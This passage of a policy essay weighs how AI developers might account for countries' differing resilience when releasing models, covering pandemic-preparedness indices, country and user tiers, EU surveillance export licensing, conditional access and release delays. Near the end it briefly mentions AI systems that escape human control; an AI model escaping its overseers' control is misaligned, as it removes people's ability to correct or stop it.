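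Some of the evidence was also thin or contradictory. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier, yet only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The trial used the number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of security professionals. The AI model Claude supplied one entry, a grade of B− for Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies. The trial identified some sensible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and screening of DNA orders, but these would not prevent a government from sending its citizens hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts, as Australia's did.

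Gandhi and colleagues say developers could use such an assessment to set safeguards by country. For example, a model might refuse more requests about hacking where defences are weak. The researchers describe the framework as a preliminary input to such decisions. It can't support much more than that until someone tests whether its indicators predict harm.

### Testing the Global Health Security Index on COVID-19

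Researchers have run that test for pandemics, though nobody can yet run it for AI. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which supplied many of the entries in the Australian trial, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for outbreaks. It ranked the United States first when it came out in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 spread.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a weak correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million people in early 2020, which means that countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) examined the larger EU countries and Britain over a longer period. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021, when countries rated as better prepared tended to report fewer deaths.

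Reporting bias explains part of the early result, because countries with good laboratories and registries count more of their dead. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for this in stages, comparing countries 300 days after their first case and adjusting for income. Each extra 10 per cent on the index was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. After a correction for missing data, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after a further correction for age, 10 per cent fewer. Only the last estimate comes close to statistical significance.

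Age matters because COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and well-prepared countries tend to have more of them. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

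ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (American death rate × population)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the American death rate is 0.05 per cent below the age of 60 and 1 per cent above it. At those rates, a young country with 10 million people under 60 and 1 million over would have 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000 deaths. If it actually has 30,000, its ratio is 2. An older country with 8 million people under 60 and 3 million over would have 4,000 + 30,000 = 34,000 deaths. If it actually has 34,000, its ratio is 1. Both countries have 11 million people, and the older one lost more of them, but its deaths were half as high relative to the number expected for its age structure.

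Across 183 countries, this adjustment changed the correlation between the index and excess deaths from 0.11 to −0.39. The index's measure of government effectiveness correlated more strongly with excess deaths than the full index did, at −0.60. The American ranking still looks wrong, because 40 of 57 high-income countries had a lower ratio than the United States.

The improvement depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths, the overall index no longer predicted fewer deaths. Only its "risk environment" category, which covers political, social and economic conditions, still did. The team also had a stake in the result. According to the GHS Index website,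 some of the team came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 across 59 countries with complete monthly records. The relationship was mostly no longer significant when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. The groups are small, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect, but the result raises a further doubt about the index, which may mostly have separated richer countries with strong institutions from the rest. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, also reports no meaningful relationship for islands, so one score does not suit every kind of country.

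Trust may matter more than formal preparedness in a pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries, found no link between the GHS Index, a measure of preparedness, and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries with less corruption and more trust had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level might have cut infections by 40 per cent (uncertainty range 24 to 51 per cent).

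An index of readiness for AI would be harder to test than a pandemic index, because nobody has a count of AI's victims comparable to excess deaths. The pandemic results suggest giving more weight to general institutions, such as an effective and honest government, than to the number of emergency plans. An AI index might distinguish Denmark from a country at war, but it would be a poor basis for deciding between two middle-income countries with similar scores.

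### Counting the most exposed societies before release

Developers usually release a model in many countries at once, but defences improve country by country. Better protection for hospitals in California doesn't protect a hospital in Malawi. If attackers disable a power grid in a country with few electrical engineers, the power may stay off for weeks longer than in a country with many. A developer that judges a release by its home country's resilience will therefore underestimate the harm.

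Suppose, using the invented values from earlier, that a new model adds one unit of capability to two societies. It does 2.8 units of harm in the resilient society and 9.2 in the fragile one, and brings each of them 5 units of benefit. A developer that considers only the resilient society finds a net gain of 2.2 units and releases the model. Across both societies, however, the model does 12 units of harm and brings 10 of benefit, so withholding it is better by 2 units.

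Real societies will not fit the pattern neatly. A clinic that keeps paper records cannot lose them to a hacker, so a poor country may be less exposed to some attacks than a rich one. Some defences are also much easier to copy from another country than an independent court is. Airports around the world adopted new security procedures after the attacks of September 2001, and a software update written in Seattle works in Lilongwe.

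Critics may object that this is paternalism, since an American company would be deciding that Malawians are better off without a tool they want. The objection is reasonable, especially if the company counts only the harm and ignores what a clinic or school could do with the model. But releasing a model is also a decision made for other people, including people who never use it but whose savings may be stolen by someone who does. It would be better to let the affected societies help decide. Gandhi and colleagues want affected communities to help choose which risks an assessment covers and how much each one matters.

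Consultation should include journalists, judges and doctors as well as ministers. It should not give any government a veto over release, because a ruler could then block a model that helps the opposition.

### Tiers by country

The simplest way to act on such an assessment is to put countries into tiers. In the example, withholding the model only from the fragile society prevents 9.2 units of harm but loses 5 units of benefit. The net gain of 4.2 units is about twice the gain from withholding it everywhere, and the resilient society keeps its benefits.

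That calculation assumes that all the harm in the fragile society comes from people who live there. If half of it comes from criminals abroad who still have the model, exclusion prevents only 4.6 units of harm and forgoes 5 units of benefit, leaving the fragile society worse off. Country tiers work much better against domestic surveillance, where the government is the user, than against fraud or cyberattacks.

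Even when the concern is surveillance, country tiers penalize citizens for what their governments do. If a developer excluded Uganda, the police there would lose access to the model, but so would newspapers and hospitals. The police could probably find another supplier, as Uganda's government did for its vehicle-tracking system, while a small newspaper might not be able to. Exempting newspapers and hospitals would fix this, but access would then depend on the user and not on the country alone.

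National averages are also too crude to decide which countries fall above a cut-off. The World Bank's governance scores, for example, have wide margins of error, so any cut-off will put some countries in different tiers even though their scores are not reliably different. Having officials examine each case in a wide middle band would reduce the problem, but many countries would fall in that band.

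Political misuse may be the most serious difficulty. Governments already treat access as a reward for allies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would receive hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips. She pointed out that the country bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. A government that controlled both resilience scores and access could raise its allies' scores and lower its rivals'. Countries could also raise their own scores by passing laws they do not intend to enforce.

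An independent body that published its data and let countries contest their scores would make this harder, but the US government would have little reason to accept its findings about an ally. Scores are safer for deciding where to send help and extra testing than for deciding who gets access, because a mistake would waste some money rather than cut off a whole population.

### Tiers by user

A developer or government could instead set different terms for different users in the same country. A hospital or newspaper would get the model on ordinary terms, while a security service would need a licence. Licensing officials would ask how the service planned to use the model, whom that use could harm, and whether a court or legislature could stop it.

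Suppose the fragile country's security service accounts for 6 of the 9.2 units of harm and only 1 of the 5 units of benefit. Withholding the model from the service alone averts 6 units of harm and forgoes 1 unit of benefit, a net gain of 5. Excluding the whole country would gain only 4.2, and its hospitals and newspapers would lose the model. The approach also fits the Huawei findings, in which similar equipment was associated with more repression mainly where rulers faced few constraints.

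Security services can get around such a rule by using a front company or a state hospital's account. To prevent this, developers would have to check who their customers are, and the records could put people at risk. A repressive government would want a list of newspapers that use a foreign AI system, for example. Strict checks should therefore apply to the most capable tools and the largest customers, not to every reporter who uses a chatbot.

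### The human rights test in EU export law

The European Union already has a rule of this kind for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation has special provisions for cyber-surveillance products, such as systems for intercepting telephone calls. National authorities must consider whether the buyer might use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user, so the authorities can judge a particular police force without scoring its whole country.

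EU member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They approved 293 and refused 13, a refusal rate of about 4 per cent of decisions. In 2023 they approved 330 and refused 20, a rate of about 6 per cent. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the 2024 applications included 233 for interception systems, 46 for monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software, which breaks into phones and computers.

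A low refusal rate could mean that the law works well because exporters who expect a refusal do not apply, or that officials approve almost anything. It is impossible to tell which from the published figures. The EU reports product types and destinations separately, so readers cannot see which technology went to which country (Quartz, 2026). Human Rights Watch says this practice undermines the law's transparency requirements. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these products that publishing the two together could reveal commercial secrets.

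Human Rights Watch found that EU companies had exported interception systems and intrusion software to countries such as Azerbaijan and Rwanda. According to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*, the group wants stricter checks and full disclosure, and the Commission was due to evaluate the export law in 2026. Secrecy about these exports seems hard to justify, since the Commission could publish refusals and approvals by country after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors.

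The EU's dual-use export rules would miss most uses of a frontier model. They define cyber-surveillance products as ones specially designed for covert surveillance, so they would not cover a general chatbot that police use to sort thousands of intercepted messages. A critique in Scoop's 2021 article *New EU Dual Use Export Control Rules Finally Adopted* called the rules a minimum baseline and urged governments to control biometric identification systems. A version for AI would have to depend on the buyer and the intended use rather than on the product's design.

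The EU's experience helps with the question of who has the right to judge another society. A government that refuses to let its own companies sell spyware is deciding what those companies may take part in, without claiming to govern the buyer's country. It can make that decision more legitimate by passing a public law, giving reasons and letting the exporter appeal to a court. But the people the buyer's police might spy on usually have no part in the procedure. Licensing authorities could at least accept evidence from them and from local journalists, and keep their names confidential.

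### Access tied to safeguards

Another approach gives a government access to the model on condition that it puts protections in place. Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, argues for this using the example of the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. The region has identity, payroll and public-service systems that could benefit from AI, but drones and missiles struck it 809 times between February and April 2026. Its institutions are under stress but not poor. Aqrawi-Whitcomb argues that governments like this one should not have to go without AI, because they have too few staff and so may gain the most from it.

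She proposes four terms for contracts that involve essential services:

- a data sheet that describes where the system's data came from and its known limits;
- a log of decisions that auditors can examine;
- a procedure that names who can pause, override or reverse a decision;
- a plan for running the service when data, internet connections or staff fall below a safe level.

The government should insist on them before it signs. The region's digital payroll programme serves more than 800,000 people. Once their salaries depend on an AI system, the government can no longer credibly threaten to drop the supplier.

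These terms would have helped in several of the welfare cases. A log would have let auditors in Telangana see why the software matched a rickshaw puller to someone else's car. But a named official who works for the minister may not dare to overrule the minister's system, so the contract should also require audits by a body the ministry does not control and a right of appeal for the people affected. Important appeal rulings should be public, as the Robodebt inquiry recommended.

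Aqrawi-Whitcomb intends the buyer to set the conditions, which is less paternalistic than having a foreign developer set them. The developer may still need to apply some pressure, because a minister who wants quick savings may prefer to skip the audits. She also warns that long lists of requirements could exclude local firms or produce paperwork that protects nobody. She would keep only the requirements that help an institution understand, challenge, pause or safely scale back a system.

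The conditions are hard to enforce. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a government that breaks the terms, but stopping a payroll system would mainly hurt the people waiting for their salaries. The developer could block new uses first, and the plan for running the service without AI would limit the damage if it also had to cut off existing ones. Conditions therefore work best where the developer and the government both want accurate results, as with salaries and benefits. They do little to restrain a security service that intends to spy on the opposition, because it would sign the terms and then break them.

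### When open-weight models fill the gap

All of these designs become less effective as open-weight models improve. Attackers could, for example, recover half of a withheld model's capability from open-weight models while defenders recover only a fifth. This is because an attacker needs only one success and can tolerate many failures, while a hospital needs software that works every day and a supplier who will take responsibility for it.

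If attackers recover a share A and defenders a share D, the result of withholding the model from both societies in the example is

net gain = 12 × (1 − A) − 10 × (1 − D)

With A = 0.5 and D = 0.2, withholding averts 6 units of harm and forgoes 8 units of benefit, so a net gain of 2 becomes a net loss of 2. Withholding breaks even when attackers recover a third of the capability, since it then averts 8 units of harm and forgoes 8 of benefit. The table applies the same shares to the harmful and beneficial uses under each design.

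| Who goes without the model | Net gain with no substitute | Net gain with open-weight substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both societies | 12 − 10 = 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| The fragile society | 9.2 − 5 = 4.2 | 4.6 − 4 = 0.6 |
| Its security service only | 6 − 1 = 5 | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 |

In this example, narrow limits look better than broad ones because they deny less to people who would use the model well. The result depends on the invented shares, and withholding would look better if defenders could recover more than attackers, for example because open-weight developers helped hospitals set up their systems.

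### Delayed release and adaptation buffers

The shares also change with time. Toner explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can track the few companies that can afford to train them. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. For example, the ability to help a novice attack a power grid may need a huge data centre at first, but only a good home computer a few years later.

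Controls on nuclear weapons have not faced a similar problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that enforcing them was extremely costly even though the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb steadily shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

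She concludes that governments should stop trying to permanently prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading and should use the time before they spread. During this period, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, power companies could repair their software, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment, screen DNA orders and prepare to make vaccines faster.

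Governments and developers can give defenders more time to prepare for a dangerous capability by delaying its wide release or by forecasting it earlier. For example, if researchers foresee the capability six months before any developer's model has it, and open-weight models gain it a year after that first model, defenders have 18 months to prepare instead of 12.

Toner accepts that this may not be enough. AI could advance so fast that several dangers arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. The Chinese model Kimi K3 arrived soon after Mythos, which suggests that buffers can be short. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

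A delay gives every country the same number of months to prepare, but some countries need longer than others. Suppose a resilient society needs 6 months to secure its hospitals and a fragile one needs 24. A 12-month delay gives the resilient society twice the time it needs and leaves the fragile one half prepared. Extending the delay by 6 months would still not be enough, but sending engineers and money would be if they cut the fragile society's preparation time to 12 months. Without such help, a delay makes everyone wait for the benefits and mostly protects societies that were already fairly safe.

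Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why companies tend to spend too little on helping societies absorb shocks. Everyone benefits when a society can absorb them, but the costs fall on whoever slows a release or keeps emergency staff on standby. Uncertainty makes the underspending worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players stopped contributing to a shared fund when they did not know how much would prevent a disaster, even though they all wanted to prevent it.

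Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do, and how much they would spend, if a given danger appeared. They could put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The proposal does not single out fragile countries, and it would let the authority restrict who can read the plans. If health and power agencies in those countries could not read them, they would not know what help to expect. A developer could instead state publicly, before a delay begins, which agencies it will help and when the delay will end.

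A fixed end date also avoids some of the objections to country tiers, because it applies to everyone without ranking societies. Extensions should need a public reason. Without that requirement, a temporary delay could become the permanent exclusion that Toner opposes.

Delaying the release of an AI system helps against dangers that people can prepare for within months or a few years, such as cyberattacks and some biological threats. It does much less to prevent repression. A year's delay would not give Uganda judges who can stop the security forces, because new courts usually take much longer to gain authority. When the buyer is a government that courts cannot restrain, a licence that depends on the user and the intended use would protect people better than a later release date.
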